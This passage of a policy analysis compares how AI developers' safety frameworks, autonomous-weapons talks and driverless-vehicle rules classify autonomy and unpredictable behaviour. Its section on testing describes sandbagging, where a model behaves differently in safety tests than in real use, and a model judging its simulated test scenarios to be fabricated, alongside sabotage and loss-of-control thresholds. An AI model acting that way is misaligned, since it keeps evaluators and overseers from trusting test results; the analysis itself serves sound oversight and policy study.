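- **Operating environment:** diversity and dynamism
- **Operational independence:** from intervention and from oversight

A single autonomy score can hide the difference between independence from intervention and independence from oversight. An airliner's crew may go an hour without touching the controls but still have to watch the displays, so the automation is fairly independent of intervention but not of oversight. Porter and colleagues also warn that a single scale makes it easy to play down risk, because a developer can describe a system as "just" level 1 or 2 even if its environment changes quickly and its behaviour is hard to control.

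Underspecification is the dimension closest to surprise. It ranges from level 0, where engineers have written all of a system's requirements as rules, to level 5, where they have mostly given it high-level objectives. A system at level 5 will probably surprise people more often, but its level depends on how engineers built it and doesn't change when a new operator takes over. The level is still an unreliable guide to surprise, because the flight computers that surprised so many pilots followed fixed rules, which would put them at or near level 0.

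Four dimensions with six levels each allow 1,296 different profiles, and eight allow 1,679,616. The extra detail helps an engineer compare two versions of a robot, but it helps a regulator less because someone still has to decide which duties apply to each profile. Porter and colleagues don't rank the dimensions, leaving users to set priorities that suit their purpose.

### What developers' safety frameworks measure

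The largest AI developers have had to make such choices for their own models. OpenAI treats self-improvement as one of three tracked categories, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for it. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this from either of two signs:

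- an agent that is a superhuman research scientist
- a whole generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months

At High, OpenAI requires stronger security. At Critical, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

"Self-improvement" here means speeding up AI research, not self-modification. A model could reach the Critical threshold by designing its successor on its developer's orders, without changing any of its own parameters, while a small program that rewrites its own settings every night would fall far below it. A regulator therefore could not rely on these thresholds to identify self-modifying systems.

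The sign based on speed comes late. In OpenAI's example, a generation of improvement takes four weeks, so if "several months" means three, about three generations would pass before the company could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The other sign should come earlier, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a commentary, objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman research scientist" differs from today's narrower superhuman systems. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5.

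Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years of progress in one, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, a year at double speed would bring a gain of about 81-fold.

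Such thresholds are hard to apply, even for a company that can study its own model. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and deception, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later on. The threshold doesn't require evidence that the system is inclined to do this. A developer can cross it by giving a capable model more access, much as giving an agent a new tool can change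 its profile.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from foreseeable paths to severe harm and asks which capabilities a model would need for each. An "alert threshold" is meant to warn the company before a model reaches a critical capability level. The 2026 version groups misalignment with AI research and adds a lower level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). To judge research ability, Google DeepMind may look at how much AI has sped up its own work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

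OpenAI's treatment of replication and resource acquisition is less settled. It lists both under a research category, meaning it is still working out how they could cause severe harm and how to measure them. Resource acquisition also appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, and one example of the highest is a model that can gain resources "against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

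None of these thresholds depends on whether anyone was surprised, but surprise could still affect a model's tier indirectly. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It did so for cybersecurity when it announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. An unexpected test result might create this kind of doubt. OpenAI also accepts reports from employees and users as possible signs of a safety incident, so a surprised operator can prompt a review without changing the model's tier.

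### Four systems under four criteria

Applying the criteria to familiar systems shows how differently they sort them. The entries describe typical versions, and a developer could build exceptions.

| System | Surprises operators? | Sets its own goals? | Modifies itself? | Acquires resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule autopilot | Often, especially new ones | No, it follows targets and rules that people set | No | No |
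| Chess engine | Yes, with individual moves | No, it always tries to win | Not during a game | No, it gains only pieces on the board |
| Robotaxi | Sometimes, in unusual traffic | No, the passenger picks the destination | Not on the road, if its developer installs all updates | No, beyond asking for remote help |
| Coding agent with internet access | Yes | Rarely, as far as anyone can tell | It can, if it has permission to edit its own files | It can, through credentials, downloads and rented servers |

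Surprise is the only criterion that all four systems meet, so it does little to distinguish them. Goal-setting hardly distinguishes them either, because people assign the main goal in every case. Only the coding agent meets the self-modification and resource acquisition criteria, which fits the intuition that it can act more independently than an autopilot.

However, the three rival criteria put the robotaxi in the same group as the chess engine, even though a robotaxi can kill someone. A measure of agency can't replace a measure of possible harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale handles this better, giving the self-driving car a 4 and AlphaGo a 1.

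The entries for the coding agent also depend on its set-up. If its developer removes internet access and makes its configuration files read-only, two of the entries change, though the model is the same. A category based on those entries would have to apply to the whole system, and the developer would have to reassess the system whenever an operator connected a new tool.

### Testing, observers and gaming

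A criterion is more useful to a regulator if someone can test for it before deployment, if different observers reach the same answer, and if companies can't easily manipulate it.

| Criterion | Can someone test for it before deployment? | Does it depend on the observer? | How could a company game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator surprise | Only by guessing what future operators will expect | Heavily | Warn operators about every possible behaviour |
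| Goal-setting | Partly, but tests may miss goals nobody thought of | Somewhat, because people disagree about what counts as a sub-goal | Assign a goal so broad that it covers everything |
| Self-modification | Yes, by letting the system try in isolation | Little, once people agree on what the system includes | Store memory and instructions outside the official system |
| Resource acquisition | Yes, with dummy accounts and money | Little, once there is a list of what the system started with | Grant very broad access at the start |

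A model may also distort its own test results. OpenAI uses "sandbagging" to mean a model's ability and tendency to behave differently in safety tests than in real use. It proposes either finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or assuming that the model's true ability is near the top of the plausible range. Assuming high ability works for replication or resource acquisition, where testers can estimate the most a model could do. It works less well for goal-setting, because assuming the worst about a model's hidden goals would put nearly every capable model in the strictest category.

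Isolation creates a related problem, because testers can't safely let a model steal real credentials, and a model that recognises credentials as fake may take them more or less readily than real ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, usually reasoned that the command results in its simulated scenarios were fabricated. Its score in those scenarios might be a fair measure of its skill but a poor guide to how often it would attack a real company.

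All four criteria need a record made before use, but some of these records can be more complete than others. An engineer can list every account, server and budget she has given a coding agent, and software can compare the list with what the agent later used. If the list includes unlimited access, an auditor can see that and treat it as a risk in itself. The engineer's expectations are harder to write down. She might never think to mention that the agent should not create a false identity, and a reviewer would then have to decide whether she expected it not to or had never considered it.

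## How do weapons rules treat unpredictable behaviour?

People who launch a weapon need to know what it will do, and governments have argued for more than a decade about how to require this in rules for autonomous weapons. The term usually means weapons that find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Most of the argument takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and a few other weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts drafts possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons and can adopt them only by consensus.

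Governments can make unpredictability part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, in which case the rules don't cover predictable weapons. Or they can define the weapon by what it does and forbid armies to use it when they can't foresee its effects.

The word "unpredictable" can also refer either to a weapon's individual actions or to its overall effects. Suppose an army sends a drone to circle over an area of desert for two hours and destroy up to four radar trucks. The commander can't tell which trucks it will hit, or when, but its overall effects are fairly predictable because she knows where it may attack, for how long, how many times and what it will look for.

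### Unpredictability in the definition

The UK Ministry of Defence used predictability to distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones in JDP 0-30.2, its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, which it has since withdrawn. Under the doctrine, an automated system follows fixed rules, and anyone who knows them can predict its output. An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses its own actions. According to the doctrine, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity will be predictable, although "individual actions may not be".

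Knowing a system's rules is less help in predicting its behaviour than this assumes. Flight computers follow fixed rules but surprised pilots who had lost track of which rule applied, and Langton's ant surprised researchers who knew exactly how it worked. The doctrine's description of autonomous aircraft is better. It fits both the desert drone and a strong chess program, whose wins are easier to predict than its moves.

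Yet the drone probably wouldn't count as autonomous under the doctrine, because it can recognise a radar truck without understanding anyone's intent. The doctrine uses unpredictability to help describe autonomous systems, but its requirement that they understand intent excludes most weapons. In 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised the definition as out of step with those of most other governments and recommended bringing it into line. Under this definition, a government can truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while building weapons that choose their own targets.

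China gave human expectations a more explicit role. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and lists five basic traits of the unacceptable kind:

- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
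- killing and maiming regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target
- "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations"

The fifth trait combines self-modification with surprise. The weapon must learn and also develop beyond what people expected of it. A drone with fixed software that attacks a bus hasn't evolved in this sense, even if nobody expected the attack.

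The paper doesn't say whose expectations count. The engineers who trained a weapon may expect it to learn new ways of dodging missiles, while the soldiers who launch it don't. A government could also keep a weapon out of the category by announcing that it expects the weapon to learn a lot. A ban also has to apply before anyone uses the weapon, when it may not yet have learned anything unexpected.

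China suggests that states could follow the example of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. An inspector can investigate this by looking at a weapon's design and purpose. It would be much harder to show that a weapon was designed to exceed its makers' own expectations. China acknowledges part of this difficulty by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution" in its paper.

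The suggested ban covers only weapons with all five traits. An army could therefore avoid it by adding an off switch or programming the weapon to spare some kinds of target, even if the weapon had learned far more than anyone expected. Unpredictability helps to define the prohibited category, but a weapon must also have the other four traits to be banned.

Critics say this definition is also too narrow. An army has little reason to want a weapon that it can't stop and that kills regardless of target, since it could kill the army's own troops. A ban limited to such weapons would hardly affect the ones that armies do want.

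China's delegates answer some of this criticism in the same paper. They write that dividing weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones should not hamper further discussion of the general definition, so the five traits need not settle which weapons count as autonomous. They also argue that a broader ban could weaken legitimate defence. A weapon may be autonomous at only some stages of the "killing chain", which runs from observation to action, and its effects are not necessarily indiscriminate. Acceptable weapons would still need regulation to ensure that they remain under human control and that people can suspend them at any time.

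The defence argument is a fair reason not to ban every weapon with some autonomous function. It is a weaker reason to require all five traits, because a weapon that nobody can stop is dangerous even if it never learns. Under the paper's definitions, such a weapon would be neither banned nor acceptable, since it would lack a trait that the ban requires but would not meet the conditions for an acceptable weapon. For acceptable weapons, China supports rules that vary by tier and category, but would leave each country to decide on its own measures. The tiers would depend on the weapon's degree of autonomy and the setting, not on how often it surprised people.

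### Defining a weapon by what it does

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a working paper, the legal scholar Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so another computer can't provide that intervention.

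The desert drone is autonomous under this test because nobody approves its individual attacks. It would still be autonomous if the commander had seen enough missions to guess every target. Elsewhere, the directive requires tests to show that such weapons will function as anticipated in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt. Unpredictability therefore limits which weapons the armed forces may use, but it does not affect whether a weapon counts as autonomous.

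If unpredictability is part of the definition, a government that successfully claims its weapon is predictable removes the weapon from the category and avoids every duty attached to it, including duties about training or accountability that would be useful for predictable weapons too. If unpredictability only restricts use, the weapon stays in the category, and the government has to back up its claim each time it wants to use the weapon somewhere new.

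A definition based on unpredictability would also be unstable, because a weapon could leave the category once its crews got used to it. Two allied armies with different training could classify the same drone differently. Under the American test, they would need to agree only on what the drone can do without an operator.

A drawback of a functional definition is its breadth. It covers a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, because the gun can select and engage targets without further intervention, even though it may follow simple rules and aim only at missiles. Someone worried about learning machines might reasonably object that the gun belongs in a different category. But states can still treat weapons in the same category differently, by restricting one heavily and another lightly or by exempting particular types by name.

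### Why the laws of war depend on expectations

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to form expectations about the effects of an attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will do can't make this comparison. The protocol also forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit as the treaty requires.

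Weapons rules treat unpredictable behaviour as a problem whether or not the weapon has agency. A bomb tied to a balloon that drifts with the wind has no goals, but it raises the same problem as a drone with unpredictable software.

A commander's sincere expectation is not enough to satisfy the law. In its 2003 judgment in the *Galić* case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. A commander who never read her drone's test results could still be at fault if it hit a bus, even if the strike surprised her.

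In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop this law, recommended that states also adopt a specific ban on autonomous weapons whose design or use means that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This would create a category of weapons banned because of their design, but if the problem is in how a weapon is used, the weapon would stay legal and the rule would restrict what armies may do with it.

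The word "explained" could make the ICRC's ban very broad. Engineers might show in thousands of trials that an image-recognition system mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar truck about once in 500 encounters, yet be unable to say why it makes a particular mistake. Its effects would be fairly predictable but hard to explain. The word "sufficiently" could allow such a system, but a strict reading might rule out most weapons that recognise targets with machine learning. Supporters of a strict reading can reply that trials cover only the conditions the testers thought of, and that an explanation is the best guide to what will happen under other conditions.

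The Red Cross also objects to some predictable weapons. In a working paper for the expert group's final session, ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It also recommended restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude a bridge that an army is using. A weapon that reliably killed exactly the people it was meant to kill would pass any test of predictability but still violate the proposed ban.

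### The Geneva text of December 2025

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by an expert group on autonomous weapons, treats unpredictability mostly as a reason to limit how armies use a weapon. The version dated 18 December was provisional, and in it "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

| Clause | What it requires | Role of unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
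| I.1 | A lethal autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks | None |
| III.2 | Nobody may use such a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances | Limits use |
| III.7.B | Those responsible for its use must be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, partly by limiting the operation | Limits use |
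| III.7.C | The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention | Indirect, since the clause limits self-modification |
| IV.2 | States should review modifications that significantly affect targeting or the weapon's anticipated effects | Can trigger a review |
| V.5 | States must investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war | Triggers a review only if there may have been a violation |

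Clause III.2 concerns a weapon's effects, so the commander of the desert drone doesn't need to know which truck it will hit first. How the clause applies also depends on the circumstances. With the same software, the drone may be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a town where delivery vans look like radar trucks from above. The effects must also be both foreseeable and limited. An army can foresee that a large enough explosion will destroy a whole district, but it can't limit the harm to the soldiers in one building.

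Clause III.7.B specifies that "those responsible for their use" must be able to anticipate the weapons' effects, while China's "evolution" leaves open who must be able to do so. An engineer's knowledge of how the weapon behaves would not be enough if the commander lacked it. Elsewhere, the text calls for testing, guidance and training to give the people in charge that knowledge. The experience of airline pilots suggests that training will leave some gaps, particularly about rare events, so it would be unwise to treat a commander's confidence as proof that she can anticipate a weapon's effects.

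The draft's other way of controlling effects is to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. These limits help even when the commander's predictions are poor. Suppose that each attack by a drone has a 2% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake in *n* attacks is:

P(at least one mistake) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

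With a limit of four attacks, this is about 8%, and with a limit of 50 it is about 64%. Real mistakes may not be independent, because the software may mistake a particular kind of water tanker for a radar truck every time it sees one. The limit is then even more useful, because the drone can't hit more than four tankers even though the commander didn't foresee the error.

However, this shows only that the army has limited the number of attacks, not that it could anticipate their effects. If one of the tankers carried fuel and stood beside a hospital, a single attack could do enormous damage, so the commander would still need to know the target area.

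The clause on mission parameters addresses a similar worry to China's fifth trait, but it doesn't mention expectations. An investigator could compare the targets, area and duration that a person authorised with those the weapon was using when it attacked. If the drone had added fuel lorries to its list of targets, that would be a change whether or not the engineers had expected it. The clause applies to changes made through machine learning during a mission, but it doesn't forbid all learning. A drone could learn to save fuel in a crosswind without altering what it may attack.

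People could still argue about what counts as a significant change. If a weapon extends its search area by 50 metres, the change might be trivial in the desert but very serious at the edge of a village.

The draft gives surprise the least weight as a reason to investigate. If the desert drone left its area, circled a hospital for ten minutes and returned without firing, its operators would rightly be alarmed. But clause V.5 requires an investigation only when an incident may involve a violation of the law, and clause IV.2 wouldn't clearly apply either, because nobody has modified the drone. An army could still choose to investigate, and it would be sensible to do so.

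### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. States were still arguing about the definition in the last week. The UN's disarmament office lists a separate set of suggestions from the group's chair, dated 31 August, that covers only the paragraph containing the definition (UNODA, 2026).

The adopted definition is still based on what the weapon does. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator intervening. The definition doesn't require anyone to be surprised, or the weapon to learn or set its own goals.

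One change does bring in a different kind of unpredictability. The December text described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, whereas the final text requires only that they are "operating together". The chair told delegates that this meant the same thing. Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! post, is not convinced. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing during the battle. He concludes that the combination that counts as an autonomous weapon "cannot necessarily be determined in advance".

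Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review new weapons to see whether the law would prohibit them. An army may find this hard if it doesn't know which radars and computers will be part of the weapon. According to Sari, the army might have to review equipment that isn't a weapon, only because it could feed information into an attack. It is unclear whether the states intended this.

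The limit on changing mission parameters seems to have survived. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on joining the consensus that it understood the limit, which it called paragraph 36(d), not to rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. On this reading, a drone may change course to avoid a missile. Whether it may fire at the missile launcher should depend on whether a person had authorised that kind of target beforehand.

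The chair had revised that paragraph the day before the report's adoption. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, he explained that the draft now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much clearer, since both words leave someone to judge whether an extra 50 metres matters.

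The revised draft also kept legal reviews and a weaker version of the requirement to understand the weapon. The December draft asked states to ensure that the people in charge understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The chair changed this to a requirement that they *can* be understood, because it is difficult to ensure that someone understands something. That is a reasonable concern, but the new wording might allow an army to give a weapon to soldiers who haven't read its manual, as long as the manual explains the weapon well.

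Delegates had also disagreed about how much foresight to require. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to keep the word "anticipated" and was concerned about how defence practitioners would implement some of the proposed edits. The word matters in practice because an army can check the anticipated effects of an attack before launching it, but the actual effects only afterwards.

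The chair removed a paragraph against states making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations had refused to accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, a rule against using a weapon with unforeseeable effects wouldn't by itself stop a country from building one.

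It is less certain whether the adopted report kept the rule against use itself. The chair didn't list the ban on effects that "cannot be anticipated and limited" among the main changes in his draft of 3 September, and Switzerland's first impression was that the draft still combined clear prohibitions with regulation. In *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair said the adopted report covered "related prohibitions", but he didn't say which ones. The paragraph on mission parameters had also moved from 37(d) to 36(d), so delegates may have deleted or merged an earlier paragraph on the final day.

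Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but that the text was good enough to start negotiations.

Even if the ban has gone, states that belong to Additional Protocol I still must not launch attacks whose effects they can't limit, and must weigh the civilian harm they expect. But they would lose a plain statement that these duties forbid an army to use an autonomous weapon whose effects it can't foresee.

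### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could not turn its text into law. That decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the states instead gave the group a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate, and any one state can block a decision under the consensus rule.

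Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for the group to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The group may still propose a ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, but its mandate no longer expressly calls for prohibitions.

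Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. This argument has some merit for unpredictability, because many states are already bound by duties to weigh expected harm and to limit a weapon's effects. But those duties don't specify who must be able to foresee what the weapon will do, how the army should test it, or whether it may change its own targets during a mission. If each state answers these questions for itself, the same drone could be lawful for one army and unlawful for its ally.

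The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks states serious about such rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could limit unpredictable weapons more strictly, since its supporters wouldn't need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

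## How do vehicle rules treat unpredictable behaviour?

In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules have the support of the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. States have agreed on much less about autonomous weapons. Vehicle regulators had the advantage that people already agreed on what driving involves, so they could classify a vehicle by which parts of driving it does. None of the main definitions depends on how predictable the vehicle is.

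### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

The best-known classification is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, from the engineering body SAE International. It has six levels, distinguished by four questions.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over if something fails? | Where does it work? |
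|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready to drive | Limited conditions |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
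| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the limited conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. These might be motorways in dry weather, or the centre of Phoenix.

The answers describe the roles the designers intended, not what people and machines do. A driver who stops watching the road while using level 1 cruise control is still the driver. A level 2 car that brakes for a shadow is still at level 2, even if it alarms the driver. Automatic emergency braking startles drivers more than most features do, but it has no level because it acts only for a moment.

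The levels are also not risk tiers. SAE calls them descriptive, and they impose no requirements. A level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around a fenced campus may well be safer than a level 2 car at motorway speed.

Expectations are part of the difference between levels 2 and 3. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, lets drivers disengage from driving only if the system can manage every situation "reasonably expected" within its domain. But these expectations are about what traffic may do to the vehicle, rather than whether the vehicle's own behaviour might surprise its driver.

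Drivers can also be surprised because they have misunderstood a level. Someone who believes a level 2 car drives itself will be surprised when she has to deal with a stopped lorry. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016. They found a gap between the clarity the levels offer and what these groups understand, though they think it would be hard to propose a clearly better system.

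### Why SAE discourages the word "autonomous"

SAE International lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". Robotics and AI researchers originally used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People later used it more broadly, to mean much the same as "automated".

SAE objects to the word "autonomous" partly because it obscures a vehicle's dependence on outside help. A robotaxi that needs data from other vehicles or advice from remote staff is less self-sufficient than the word implies.

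SAE also points out that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. The point about algorithms is fairly weak, since a machine could run on an algorithm and still adopt a goal nobody gave it, but the one about commands is stronger, because a robotaxi goes where its passenger asks. Under the new UN rules, too, choosing the destination and planning the route fall outside the driving task that the system takes over, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

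### Three legal tests

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still uses the word "autonomously". Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it, instead of an individual, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* concludes that "hands off, eyes on" steering should fail this test. A car that behaves unpredictably while its driver watches is therefore not travelling autonomously, whereas a driverless bus that makes exactly the same trip every day is.

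A vehicle must pass a broader "self-driving test" to be permitted for use as an automated vehicle. Its designers must intend it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must write its safety principles so that these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Erratic behaviour could prevent a manufacturer from proving this, so a vehicle can be refused permission because it is unpredictable, but its unpredictability doesn't change whether it travels autonomously. The official online text marks this part of the Act as "prospective", so the scheme is not yet in force.

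Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology by its capability to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It excludes vehicles whose assistance features, such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, can't do this alone or together. A test car with a safety driver has autonomous technology under the California definition because the technology could drive without her, but under the British wording the car isn't travelling autonomously while she is watching the road and ready to grab the wheel.

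The UN rules cover automated driving systems. As quoted by AUTOCRYPT, they define such a system as hardware and software "capable of continuously performing the entire Dynamic Driving Task". They also separate features that need a person to take over on request from those that don't. If a vehicle's behaviour became easier or harder to predict, its category would stay the same under all three tests.

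The forum adopted the UN rules on 24 June 2026 in two votes because countries belong to two vehicle agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that members of the 1958 agreement can sell approved vehicles in one another's countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

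Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect in roughly a month, but the secretary of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP that the date would be January 2027. The later date is more plausible for UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, because that agreement gives members six months to object. In November, officials were still preparing guidance on how to apply the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

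### Hazards that nobody has thought of

Unexpected behaviour matters when a manufacturer has to show that its vehicle is safe. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explain that the UN rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on audited safety management, monitoring after launch and a "safety case". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Investigators can later use it as a detailed baseline, comparing the vehicle's behaviour with the manufacturer's documented claims.

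The manufacturer has to consider what other road users might do. An annex to the UN regulation lists animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. When an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed that animals should count as road users, other experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. However long such a list becomes, vehicles will eventually meet something in traffic that isn't on it.

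ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may mistake a person pictured on the back of a bus for a pedestrian. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers search for unknown hazards through analysis and testing, then try to reduce the risk from the ones they find.

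Some hazards will probably escape the search. Suppose that a dangerous situation occurs at random about once every 10 million miles. The chance that it never occurs during testing is:

P(no occurrence) = e^(−test miles ÷ 10 million)

If a situation arises on average once every 10 million miles, there is about a 90% chance that it won't occur in a million test miles, so the engineers will probably launch the vehicle without having seen it. If the fleet then drives 2 million miles a week, it will encounter the situation about once every five weeks. The first such event may surprise everyone, even if the testing was careful.

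Vehicle software also changes in a more controlled way than many AI agents do. According to a document on GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems don't learn on the road. If a manufacturer retrains one, the new version must be validated again before release. An investigator can therefore find out which version was driving and rerun it.

### What companies have to report

The UN rules require manufacturers to report listed kinds of "critical" and "significant" occurrences. One is a vehicle's failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually a controlled stop, when it needs to. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the wording of this item, notes that the text doesn't require a report if the vehicle stops successfully but in an unsafe place, because the regulation doesn't define such a place. A robotaxi that stopped just past a blind bend might frighten its passengers without triggering this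 reporting duty.

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The duty depends on facts such as an injury or an airbag going off, so it applies whether or not the engineers expected the crash.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would let the government suspend a vehicle's authorisation over a single traffic infraction, even if the company objected. Ministers could also suspend it on suspicion while they investigated, but would have to lift that suspension when the inquiry ended unless they were going to take further action. They could demand information to find out "whether, how or why" a vehicle had broken the law. Section 47 also protects the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offence through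 the way the vehicle drives itself.

California came closest to counting operator surprise. For years, it required companies testing self-driving vehicles to report "disengagements", in which the technology failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. The decision to take control depended on the driver's judgement, so a nervous driver would produce more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car. A company could also improve its figures by testing on easy roads. The reports were therefore a poor way to compare companies, though they could help engineers find problems.

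### From a closed gate to a recall

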